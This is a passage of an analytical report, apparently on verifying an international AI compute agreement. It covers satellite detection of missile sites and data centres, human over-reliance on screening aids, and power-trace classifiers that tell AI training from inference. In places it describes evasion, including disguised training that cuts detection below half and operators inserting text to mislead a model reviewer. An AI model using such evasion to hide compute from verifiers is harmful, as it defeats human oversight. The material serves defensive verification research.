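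The team trained a neural network on images of 94 Chinese sites outside the region. They rotated, flipped and shifted these images to produce almost 900,000 training examples. The network averaged 98.2% accuracy in tests. It then scanned the region in 19.7 million overlapping tiles, each 256 metres across, and flagged 9,278 of them with at least 99% confidence. Another program grouped neighbouring detections into 2,079 candidate locations.

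The region contained 16 sites, as far as anyone knew, and the candidates included 15 of them, so about one candidate in 139 was a real site. Without overlaps, the region would have divided into about 1.35 million tiles, and the candidates would have filled 0.15% of them. The example with a million tiles is therefore close to the real case.

People then reviewed the candidates, while another group searched the whole region by eye:

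| Search | Reviewers | Average time | Sites found, of 16 | Wrong sites accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole region by eye | 3 with some experience | 57 hours | 12 to 15 | 0 to 2 |
| Software's candidates | 4 beginners | 42 minutes | 11 to 15 | 0 or 1 |
| Software's candidates | 2 with long experience | 43 minutes | 15 | 0 |

With the software's help, beginners were about as accurate as the more experienced group and 81 times faster. They spent little more than a second on each candidate site, which was enough because a ring of launch pads is easy to recognise. A reviewer would need much longer to tell one large flat-roofed building from another, and might need evidence from outside the image.

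All six people who reviewed the candidates missed the same site because the software never showed it to them. The network had detected it with 99.999% confidence, but in only one image tile, and the grouping program discarded isolated detections as probable errors. As in earthquake screening, an automatic step meant to save work removed a real detection. The researchers noticed the omission only because they already knew where the site was.

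The result may not carry over to hidden sites. People had recognised all 16 of the sites counted, so the total would leave out any disguised well enough to escape detection by both the analysts and the network.

### What the newer automated searches look for

Searching for several parts of a site at once can reduce false candidates, because a building that resembles one part of a missile site is less likely to have the other parts in the right places. *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites* (Cannaday, 2020) combined separate detections of a missile site's components to rank candidates better.

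A signature that few other things share is even better. *Global monitoring of methane point sources using deep learning* (2026) describes a program that finds methane plumes in data from EMIT, a NASA instrument that measures reflected sunlight at many wavelengths. Methane absorbs some of these wavelengths in a characteristic pattern. The researchers ran the program on 20,000 scenes where NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory expected few plumes. It detected 1,513 plumes, of which 1,158 remained unconfirmed after a further check. Some of those may be real but faint, so the researchers treat 1,158 as an upper limit on false positives.

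If each scene is 120 km across, as they state, that is about one unconfirmed detection per 250,000 km². The Missouri software produced one false candidate per 43 km². The two searches differ in too many ways for a fair comparison of the software, but methane's distinctive spectrum probably explains much of the difference. Solar farms and wind turbines are also easy to recognise from above, and *Global Renewables Watch* (2025) maps them from satellite images.

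Data centres are harder to identify because they look like warehouses and factories. The Federation of American Scientists is a Washington research organisation that has long analysed satellite images of nuclear sites. Its *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) describes automatic detection of data centres as still mainly conceptual. Automatic detection would require a large set of labelled images and a model that could reliably tell data centres from other industrial buildings.

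### How people found the missile silos

In 2021, Middlebury Institute researchers found roughly 120 missile silos under construction in China by searching satellite images of a broad area by eye. Decker Eveleth, working with Jeffrey Lewis, looked through commercial images of China's northern deserts for inflatable domes like those China had put over silos under construction at a training area. He found the sites near Yumen, in Gansu province, spaced roughly 3 km apart in a grid. Within weeks, Matt Korda of FAS found a second field in Xinjiang with the same pattern.

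Eveleth relied on prior knowledge for much of what software did in the Missouri study. He knew what to look for and which regions were worth searching. The silos were also easier to spot in the desert, which had few other buildings to confuse with them, and a grid of more than 100 identical domes is very unlikely to occur by chance. A single silo in an industrial district would have been much harder to notice.

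We can't estimate from the discovery how often such searches fail, because nobody knows how many comparable sites analysts have missed. The images also could not show whether a finished silo held a missile. A verifier has the same difficulty telling from satellite images whether a data centre contains chips.

### How the IAEA decides where to look

The IAEA acquired 1,768 commercial satellite images in 2023, up from 556 in 2017 but below the 2019 peak of 1,951, according to *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024), a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. That is about five images a day, which is enough to examine places the agency has a reason to look at but not to search whole countries. Its analysts compare the layout of a site with the state's declaration, look for new construction or mining, and help inspectors plan visits.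 Vapour from cooling towers can indicate whether a plant is running.

Written sources often prompt the search of satellite images. The IAEA's Open-Source Information System continually collects documents from the web, including news and scientific papers. Analysts review and label what it finds, and add useful items to a library. The agency has also built prototypes that rank new documents by relevance and sort them by stage of the nuclear fuel cycle. These could help analysts find papers that a keyword search misses because they use different words for the same process.

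Such clues can greatly reduce false alerts. If documents narrowed the search from a million tiles to 1,000, the software in the first example would raise about one false alert instead of 1,000. But the search would miss a site outside those 1,000 tiles. States that publish little and control their press leave fewer clues, so this method works worst on them, though they may be the states a verifier most needs to search.

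Governments also pass information to the IAEA, and several investigations of undeclared nuclear work began with such tips. Its statute encourages members to share what they think will help, but a government may be mistaken or want to incriminate a rival. The agency therefore checks each tip against its own data and public sources. According to Mohamed ElBaradei, a former director general whom Parada and colleagues quote, the checks can be as simple as "google searches and common sense". In 2003 the agency established that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries, including a letter signed in the name of a minister who had left office years earlier.

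Images can also be faked. A Swedish state agency once hid the headquarters of a government organisation in aerial photographs by covering the buildings with pictures of trees and fields. AI now makes such changes easier, and a state could use it to hide its own site or to invent one in another country. Software can look for traces of manipulation, but for a building that still stands, a simpler check is to order a new image from a different company. Forged images of a past event are harder to expose, because a comparison image exists only if another satellite happened to photograph the same place at about the same time.

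### The empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri

A genuine image can also mislead. In August 1998 *The New York Times* reported that American intelligence agencies had detected that North Korea was building a large underground complex at Kumchang-ri, about 40 km from the Yongbyon nuclear centre. Satellite images had shown extensive digging, and officials spoke of thousands of workers. Some analysts suspected it would house a reactor or a plant for separating plutonium. Either would have broken the Agreed Framework of 1994, under which North Korea had frozen its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors.

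North Korea denied the accusation and at first demanded $300 million for a visit. The two governments reached an agreement in March 1999. An American team inspected the site in May and found an unfinished, empty network of tunnels. The State Department concluded that the site contained neither a reactor nor a reprocessing plant, and that the tunnels were poorly suited to either. Americans visited again a year later and found no significant change.

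The analysts had correctly identified digging in North Korea but misjudged its likely purpose. Many kinds of underground facility need tunnels, and North Korea has built many for its armed forces, so the prior chance that any one tunnel was nuclear-related was low. Images of activity at China's Lop Nur test site raised a similar question about purpose in 2020.

The mistake had financial and diplomatic consequences. During the negotiations, the United States promised several hundred thousand tonnes of food, which it officially described as humanitarian aid. Congress made some of the fuel oil funding conditional on progress over Kumchang-ri, which put at risk an agreement that was keeping the Yongbyon reactor shut down. The focus on the tunnels also did nothing to uncover North Korea's acquisition of uranium-enrichment technology from Pakistan during the same period.

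The nine months between the newspaper report and the visit also weakened the result, since North Korea would have had time to remove equipment. The tunnels' size and layout were harder to change, so they were better evidence than the tunnels' emptiness. A compute agreement would need much faster inspections, because people can remove servers from a building far faster than they can rebuild a tunnel.

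### Estimating the size of a data centre

Much of the public evidence about large AI data centres comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI. Its researchers learn of sites mainly from news reports, company announcements, social media posts and existing databases, according to the institute's *Methodology*. After reading that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for cleared land and for buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. On 3 December 2026, the institute estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79%. The database may therefore be missing more than half of that capacity, even though most operators have no reason to hide their sites.

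Epoch's analysts look for three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse: large cooling units on the roof or beside the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. They then estimate its capacity from the cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat. A statistical model, built from the specifications of hundreds of products, estimates how much heat each unit can remove from its type, size and number of fans. The calculation is

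IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

where IT power is the electrical power available to the computing equipment, and the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Dividing IT power by the power that each chip needs, including its share of the server and network, gives the number of chips. If a chip draws 1 kW and the other equipment raises this to 1.74 kW, a site with 100 MW of IT power has room for about 57,000 chips.

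At a Google building in Omaha, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, and the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit for the building. In other comparisons, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of a reference value. These comparisons somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had adjusted it using the reference data. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and product specifications allow for errors of up to a factor of 2.

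Confusing one type of cooling with another can cause a larger error. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW for one building, clearly too much for its size. Some Amazon buildings have no visible cooling fans, although each can hold tens of thousands of chips.

Other evidence can expose such errors. Air-quality permits often list a site's backup generators and their power, though many countries do not publish these permits. The size of a substation can also be used to estimate a site's power supply. At xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, FAS inferred from images that a new substation would supply about 150 MW, because it was about as large as a neighbouring one of known capacity. Statements from the local utility roughly confirmed this figure.

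Analysts can also compare images with what an operator declares. In April 2025 the builder of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. In the same month, photographs from an aircraft showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus, where, according to FAS, xAI had permits for 15. The company later removed the extra turbines. In both cases the analysts knew where to look, and the foundations and turbines were visible from above.

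### Huawei's site at Horinger

Epoch's November 2026 estimate for Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, combines evidence from images with several assumptions about what is inside the buildings. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, report that the campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. They excluded the northern zone as unlikely to hold powerful AI chips because it has far fewer cooling towers. The other two zones have four apparently complete buildings, whose total IT power is 286 MW according to the cooling model.

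Three of the four buildings were operating by August. To judge this, the analysts looked for water vapour above the cooling towers, cars outside, and coloured streaks on the fans, which appear when a fan moves while the satellite takes the picture. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the IT power in use at 170 MW. That figure is lower partly because the fourth building is not yet running, and partly because Epoch AI assumes only about 76% of the racks are occupied. The occupancy rate comes from reports about the wider district, and satellite images cannot confirm it.

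The researchers also inferred the type of chip, using estimates of Huawei's sales and assuming that chips go into service four months after they are sold. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s (90% confidence interval: 36,000 to 141,000). The central estimate is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

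Despite this uncertainty, the estimate is precise enough to show that Horinger would have to register. At the speed and 40% utilisation assumed in the earlier examples, it could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in two days if the high figure is right and in eight if the low one is. The estimate is too rough to use in the accounting test, in which a 3% error already hid most violations at a large site, so inspectors would have to count the chips.

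| Question about a site | Evidence in the images | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Is it an AI data centre? | Dense cooling, generators, a substation | Sites with unusual or indoor cooling |
| How much power can it use? | Type and number of cooling units | The exact figure, often within a factor of 1.4 |
| Is it running? | Vapour, moving fans, cars | How heavily the operator uses it |
| Which chips does it have? | None | Their type and number |
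| What are they computing? | None | Whether it is training or inference |

A verifier has time to find a large site while it is being built. Workers began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023, and the first building was operating 20 months later. Free satellite images with a resolution of 10 metres can show land clearing on this scale. A site in an existing building would give much less warning.

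### Smaller sites

Analysts disagree about how large a data centre must be before satellites can reliably find it. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, put the limit at about 10 MW, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, and think detection might fail below that. The FAS report is more pessimistic. It concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW and warns that even these may be impossible to identify without prior leads, because the buildings can look too ordinary. Neither view rests on a measured detection rate like the one from Missouri. A trained imagery analyst who worked on Epoch's database wrote the FAS report, so 10 MW is better treated as an optimistic limit than as a safe one.

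Even 10 MW is too high for the agreement assumed in the earlier examples. A forbidden run under that agreement would need 3,200 chips, which would draw slightly more than 3 MW by the same conversion. MIRI's registration threshold of 16 chips corresponds to about 16 kW, which an ordinary office building can supply. An operator could also spread the chips over several places, which would weaken the signature at each one.

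Thermal images may help somewhat. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, consider infrared promising because large numbers of chips give off heat that is difficult to mask. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can take thermal images at a resolution of 3.5 metres. But factories, bakeries and cold stores give off heat too, and many more buildings use 3 MW than 100 MW. Smaller targets have weaker heat signatures and resemble more ordinary buildings, so missed detections and false positives both increase.

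Data centres are legal, so a detector that recognised every one would still leave inspectors to find out which held undeclared AI clusters. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, counts more than 1,000 data centres in China alone and notes that published estimates of the country's total capacity differ by a factor of 15. If five of 1,000 sites held undeclared AI clusters, inspectors with only a list of data centres would have to visit about 130 for an even chance of finding at least one of the five, and about 870 for an even chance of finding them all. Records of chip sales or a tip from an employee could shorten the list, and satellite images could then help inspectors prepare for the visit.

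## Dividing the work between algorithms and analysts

In the Missouri search for missile sites, reviewers could not find a site that the software had left off their list. Software can also affect what people notice in an image they do see, because a mark draws their attention to one place and they may take the absence of a mark as a sign that there is nothing to find.

### How marks change what people find

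Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories measured this effect in *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, using two search tasks that resemble parts of an inspector's work. In one, participants looked for a letter T among similar shapes with off-centre crossbars, all in grey on a cloudy grey background. In the other, they decided whether a photograph showed a cooling tower of the curved type common at nuclear power plants. Most participants were online workers. On some images, a simulated aid drew a box around a supposed target, and the researchers varied how often the aid was right, from 50% to 95%.

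Without an aid, participants judged 79% of the letter images correctly. They did better even with an aid that was right only half the time. The aid's box saves people a search when it is correct, and a wrong box does little harm because they can quickly see what is inside it.

But the more accurate the aid, the less often participants noticed its mistakes. They also answered faster, which suggests they were checking less. Missed targets were the hardest mistakes to catch, because participants had to search the whole image to notice that a box was missing. They often failed to find more than half of the unmarked targets. With no aid, they had answered correctly on 72% of images that contained a target.

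A screening aid can raise the average detection rate and still help a violator. Suppose analysts working alone find 72 of 100 violations. With an aid that marks 90 of the 100, they confirm 90% of the marked ones but find only 30% of the rest, for a total of 84. But a state that has learned how to avoid being marked now faces a 30% chance of detection instead of 72%.

Expertise may protect against this. In the cooling-tower task, with an aid that was right 80% of the time, novices did worse when the aid was wrong than when they had no aid. Nuclear fuel-cycle experts from Sandia were more accurate with the aid's correct answers than without the aid, and its wrong answers did not make them less accurate. However, the expert group was small, and medical evidence is less reassuring. *Augmentation or erosion* reviews an experiment in which very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly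 when a supposed AI suggestion was right, and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 80% to 20%.

Analysts can keep finding what software misses if searching is part of their job and they regularly succeed at it. Procopio, Young and Lewis report in *Using Machine Learning to Improve the Efficiency and Effectiveness* that from 1999 to 2009, IDC analysts added 30,606 events that the automatic list had missed, or eight or nine a day. These made up 13% of all the events the analysts approved. An analyst looking for illegal training runs, however, might not find one in a whole career.

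### Why people miss rare events

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In the original experiments by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts.

Professionals have the same difficulty. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the images showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The two settings also differed in other ways, but the radiologists presumably had more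 reason to be careful in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications. On average, making targets rarer did not significantly change people's ability to tell them from other objects, but it made people demand more evidence before reporting a target. This effect was not significantly different for professionals. Small studies tended to report larger effects, so the average may be exaggerated. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses in an experiment with 60 people to mind wandering.

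Demanding more evidence for a rare event is sensible when a missed event and a false positive are equally serious, because most suspicious cases will be harmless. For a treaty verifier, a missed violation is much more serious than a false positive, so demanding that extra evidence is dangerous.

Caruso and colleagues also found that the effect was stronger when people learned after every decision whether they had been right. An analyst would get this kind of feedback for years if the operator had a satisfactory explanation for every alert. Most of the experiments used targets that appeared in 2 to 5% of images, so applying the findings to an analyst who has never seen a real violation is an extrapolation.

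### A randomised test in breast screening

The best test of dividing work between software and experts comes from Swedish breast screening, where two radiologists normally read every examination. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to standard screening or AI-supported screening.

In the AI-supported procedure described in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, which made up 7% of the total. Radiologists saw the score from the start but did not see the software's marks on suspicious spots until the end of the reading. The researchers showed the score to make deliberate use of the effect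 of rarity, so that radiologists would look harder where cancer was likely and recall fewer healthy women where it was not.

The radiologists had instructions to recall women whom the software placed in the highest-risk group, about 1% of the total, unless the finding was obviously false, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the final results on missed cancers. Interval cancers, the closest equivalent to missed events, are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed between screenings or within two years of the last one.

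| Result | With AI | Standard procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists using AI did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false positives. The evidence that they missed fewer cancers is weaker. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, although the trial ruled out a rate 20% higher than the standard one. The share of cancers found at screening rose significantly, but radiologists found 76 more cancers, and there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing ones that would not have appeared within two years, and finding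 those raises the share without preventing an interval cancer.

The trial also compared two complete procedures, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the scores, the hidden marks or the way the work was divided.

### What carries over to a treaty

Unlike tumours, violators can adapt to the screening procedure. Under MASAI's rules, a violator who learned how to get a low score would face one reviewer instead of two. To counter this, a verifier could send a random tenth of low-scoring cases to a second reviewer. With MASAI's proportions, this would increase the number of reviews by about 9%, and a low score would no longer guarantee a single review.

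In medicine, missed cases also tend to become known. The Swedish researchers could look up later diagnoses in a cancer registry, but a secret training run may never be discovered, so a verifier could not fill in the last two rows of the table. Even with 600 cancers found at screening, the trial left the effect on interval cancers uncertain. A verifier with five violations a year could learn little from a similar comparison and would have to rely largely on staged violations.

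### Remedies and their costs

Some obvious remedies have failed in experiments. People still missed targets more often when targets were rare, even if they were made to wait before answering or shown which parts of an image they had not yet looked at, as recounted in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026). Five other remedies are more promising for a verifier, though each has a drawback.

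**Accepting more false positives.** Gastelum and colleagues recommend setting aids to mark too much rather than too little, because people notice a wrong box more easily than a missing one. Checking the extra marks takes analysts' time, and how much depends on how many cases the software examines. In the earlier example with 10,000 site-months, doubling the false-flag rate from 1% to 2% would raise the number of alerts from two a week to four. In a search of a million buildings, it would add 10,000 alerts. Too many false alerts can also lead people to ignore the aid.

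Software that removes false alerts before analysts see them can also remove real events. Procopio and colleagues trained a program to recognise the automatic IDC events that analysts would reject. Their best version was right 83% of the time, but it would have discarded at least 15% of the real events, and they judged it not good enough to use.

A second, independent review doubles the work on every case that gets one. European guidelines recommend it for mammograms, but several countries have too few radiologists to sustain it, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. Experiments have produced mixed results on whether it reduces people's tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. One reason may be that people tend to miss the same difficult targets. *Errors in visual search* reports that misses of clearly visible targets were almost random,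 while people missed more of the faint ones repeatedly.

If two reviewers each miss 30% of violations independently, both miss the same violation 9% of the time. If half of each reviewer's misses are violations that nobody can see in the evidence, the two together still miss about 18%. A second reviewer therefore helps most when given different evidence, such as network records if the first reviewer had power readings.

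**People can review a case before seeing the software's answer.** MASAI used this order for its marks, and the IDC used it for the NET-VISA button. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, two radiologists read each examination without seeing the software's result. If the software's score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had selected it. This worked better than the usual double reading, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The method keeps the first judgement independent but saves no time on that review, because people must still examine every case. It suits a verifier's short list of alerts better than a search of satellite images.

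**Planted test cases.** Airport software already inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags and tells screeners immediately when they have spotted one. Becker and colleagues tested the idea with students searching for letters. In one experiment, adding 50 planted targets to 150 ordinary images raised the share of ordinary targets that participants found from 68.7% to 74.4%. In another, participants looked for two different letters, and planting only one did not help them find the other. Analysts trained on planted violations might likewise overlook a method of cheating that nobody planted.

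Planting targets is not clearly better than a second review. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, compared the two methods at equal workload, using artificial images and participants who were not radiologists. With planted targets, participants found more real ones but also raised more false alarms, and there was no convincing evidence that they had become better at telling targets from non-targets.

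The stronger argument for planting violations is that it measures how often analysts miss them. Evans and colleagues suggested it as a routine audit for hospitals. If analysts missed 10 of 100 planted violations, the verifier could say with 95% confidence that they miss between 5% and 18% of violations of that kind. With two alerts a week, adding one planted violation a week would increase the workload by half. It would also raise the share of alerts showing a violation from 5% to 36%, enough to make violations seem much less rare. In the hospital study, radiologists learned that a case was planted only if they tried to file an abnormal report. A treaty body would need a similar safeguard to prevent planted violations from being reported to governments as real.

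**Sampling cleared cases.** Checking a random sample of the cases the detector clears reveals regular failures better than single misses, as with camera footage. In the example, the detector clears about 9,900 site-months a year. Suppose analysts examine 500 of them, nearly five times the number of alerts, and recognise 70% of the violations they see. If the detector had missed five violations, the analysts would have only a 16% chance of finding at least one. If it had missed 50, as it might if four sites were hiding runs all year, the chance would be about 83%. Sampling also prevents a violator from being certain that nobody will look.

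A compute verifier with few alerts could apply the first four remedies to every alert. Sampling would take most of its analysts' time, so the verifier could start with a smaller sample and expand it when planted cases or tips suggested a weakness in the detector.

### Analysts working with language models

Language models can read job records and operators' explanations as well as images, so they could help with most of an analyst's work. A 2024 medical trial gives some idea of how professionals use them. Fifty doctors worked through written cases with or without access to a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The doctors evidently failed to use much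 of what the model could do. Today's models are far more capable than the one tested.

More recent trials differ on whether doctors rely too much on such help. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a sign of over-reliance when a model made suggestions during the conversation. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers could not reliably tell which notes came from doctors who had the chatbot's help, which suggests that the doctors were not copying its assessments.

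Asking a model to explain its answer may not solve the problem of over-reliance. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that explanations do not consistently reduce it and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. People also defer more when an answer is hard to check. An analyst can check a box drawn around a cooling tower in a second, but checking a model's conclusion that a month of computing was lawful could take days.

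### Letting AI do the review

If people add little to a model's judgement, a verifier could let the model review alerts alone. Boredom would not affect its reviews, and it could examine all 10,000 site-months as closely as analysts examine 105 alerts. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports some supporting evidence from the ScreenTrustCAD breast screening study, in which software alone found about 2% fewer cancers than two radiologists, which met the study's standard for being no worse.

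The main objection is that a violator can adapt to the model. If every case goes to the same model, a trick that works once may work everywhere, and a state with a copy could test tricks on it in private. Operators would supply many of the records and could add text written to mislead the model. Governments might also distrust a reviewer built by a rival's company.

These objections apply mainly to letting a model clear cases. A model that can only add alerts cannot hide a violation that the existing detector has caught. It could recheck the roughly 9,900 site-months that the detector had cleared and send the most suspicious to analysts. If it flagged 1% of them, analysts would have about 99 more alerts a year. The analysts would still decide what each alert meant, consistent with the IAEA workshop's advice that AI should not recommend safeguards conclusions.

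## Telling a prohibited training run from permitted computing

The example with 10,000 site-months assumed a detector that catches 99% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of innocent cases. Whether anyone can build one for AI training depends on what a verifier can measure at a declared data centre and how clearly those measurements separate training from other work.

### What a verifier could measure

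*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, reviews most of the possible sources of data. Sources that show more about a computation also tend to expose more secrets. A hash, mentioned in the table, is a short code calculated from data, and the code changes if anyone alters the data.

| Source of data | What it measures | Who must install or trust it | What it could expose |
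|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | How much computing a site could do | Inspectors count, and the operator must let them in | The site's location and size |
| Power draw | Electricity use over time | The verifier installs its own meter | Levels of activity; very fast measurements can also reveal a model's structure |
| Network traffic | Data passing between chips, or in and out of a site | Both sides must vet the recording device | Weights, training data and customers' requests, unless the device keeps only hashes |
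| Hardware counters | A chip's own readings of power, temperature and memory use | The verifier must trust readings from machines the operator controls | Levels of activity, but not the model or data |
| Operator logs | Which jobs ran, when and on which chips | The operator writes them, so the verifier must check them | Research plans and customers |
| Recomputation | Whether a declared job gives the declared result | Both sides must trust the computers that repeat the job | Weights, data and code |

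A chip count sets an upper limit on a site's computing, but power draw alone narrows that limit very little. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured how much the energy per operation varies on Nvidia's A100 chips. In the worst case, a power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity, a figure that can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. Repeating the declared work and adding other restrictions reduced this to 5.9%. At the 100,000-chip site in the earlier example, a forbidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take only 1.3% of the maximum capacity over 90 days. A verifier therefore also needs to know what kind of computation the chips are doing.

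### Why training and inference leave different traces

In each step of training, the chips run a batch of data through the model, calculate how to change each weight, exchange their results and update the weights. Calculating the changes takes about twice as many operations as running the data through. The chips have to wait for the slowest one, so thousands of them work and pause together.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a published model of how chips' power draw rises and falls during training. In the model, each training step takes about a second. The chips compute for 55 to 80% of that time, and their power draw falls by about 30% while they exchange results. A meter on the building's power supply could record this cycle as a regular rhythm.

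Inference has no such common step. Servers continually add new requests and drop finished ones, so their power draw varies irregularly. For each request, the chip first reads the whole prompt, which keeps its arithmetic units busy, as training does. It then writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, at a rate limited by the speed of its memory.

The difference between training and inference is also visible over longer periods. Training keeps chips near full power for days or months, while power use during inference varies with customers' demand, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026). *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites an older study of cloud data centres in which training left about 3% of the power supply to spare, compared with about 21% for inference, because the training servers reached their peaks together.

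Training also produces heavy traffic between chips, and a run regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that let it continue after a crash. A checkpoint of a very large model can take up several terabytes, so saving it causes a burst of traffic to storage. Researchers have concentrated on power and chip activity, and it is unclear how well checkpoints would work as a signal.

### How accurately software recognises training

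In 2026, researchers tested several ways of telling training from other work. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained a classifier on nine readings that Nvidia chips report about themselves once a second. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around one chip's power cable to avoid relying on the chip's own readings. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, also used a probe, but compared the current with recordings of permitted work.

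| Study | Hardware | Data | Main result | False positives | Does the main result cover disguised training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 9 models of Nvidia chip | 1,404 runs | 98.2% accuracy | 3.1% | Yes |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 | 930 recordings, covering 17 AI models and 25 non-AI workloads | 97% accuracy | 2.4% of prompt-reading in Kimpson's later test | No |
| Kimpson | One H200 | 62 runs, 23.4 hours | At least 99.9% of training recordings flagged | 0.6% when writing answers, 0.1% when idle | Yes |
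| Kimpson and colleagues | None (simulation) | 200 simulated recordings of each kind per test | At least 96% of training detected | 1%, set in advance | No |

The two results without disguised training apply only to cooperative operators. Operators who disguise training can lower detection to below half in the worst case measured, though most disguises also slow the training or require more computing.

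In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, 97% of the recordings the classifier flagged as training were training, but so were more than half of all the recordings. With the same error rates and the base rate from the site-month example, 5 in 10,000, fewer than 2% of alerts would be correct.

A verifier could improve on this by considering many chips together. At a site with 100,000 chips, a false positive rate of 3.1% would flag about 3,100 chips doing permitted work at any moment, nearly as many as the 3,200 that a prohibited run would need. If the errors were independent, the number of false flags would usually stay within about 110 of its average, so 3,000 extra flags would be obvious.

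Classifier errors on chips doing the same work are unlikely to be independent, however. Kimpson took two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp and tested them on new recordings of permitted work. The one trained only on ordinary workloads wrongly flagged 2.4% of the recordings of a chip reading prompts. The one also trained on examples of disguised training flagged all of them, though it also caught disguised training that the first missed. Differences in measuring equipment may explain part of this result. But some data centres dedicate whole groups of servers to reading prompts, and these could all trigger the alert at once, an error that averaging over more chips would not remove.

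### Comparing a chip with its declared work

Kimpson's own method detects training without learning from examples of it. Inspectors record a chip's current while it does each kind of work the operator has declared. Software learns the characteristics of these recordings and later raises an alert when the current departs from them. In the experiment, the declared work was reading prompts, writing answers and idling. The software ran continuously and detected all 188 episodes of undeclared training, typically within 3 seconds. The episodes lasted from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The software raised one false alert in 8.8 hours of declared work.

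One false alert in 8.8 hours is a low rate for one chip, but a site with a sensor on each of 100,000 chips would get about 11,000 false alerts an hour. That is too many to handle, so a verifier would have to act only when there were alerts from many chips at once. The true rate is also uncertain, because the 8.8 hours included only about half an hour of a chip generating answers. The software raised no false alerts in that time, but the rate for this kind of work could be as high as six an hour.

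An alert from this method means that a chip is doing something undeclared, which may not be training. When the chip ran undeclared non-AI programs, the alarm was on 99.8% of the time. That suits an agreement that requires operators to declare everything, but an operator who forgot to list a scientific simulation would cause the same alert as one training a forbidden model.

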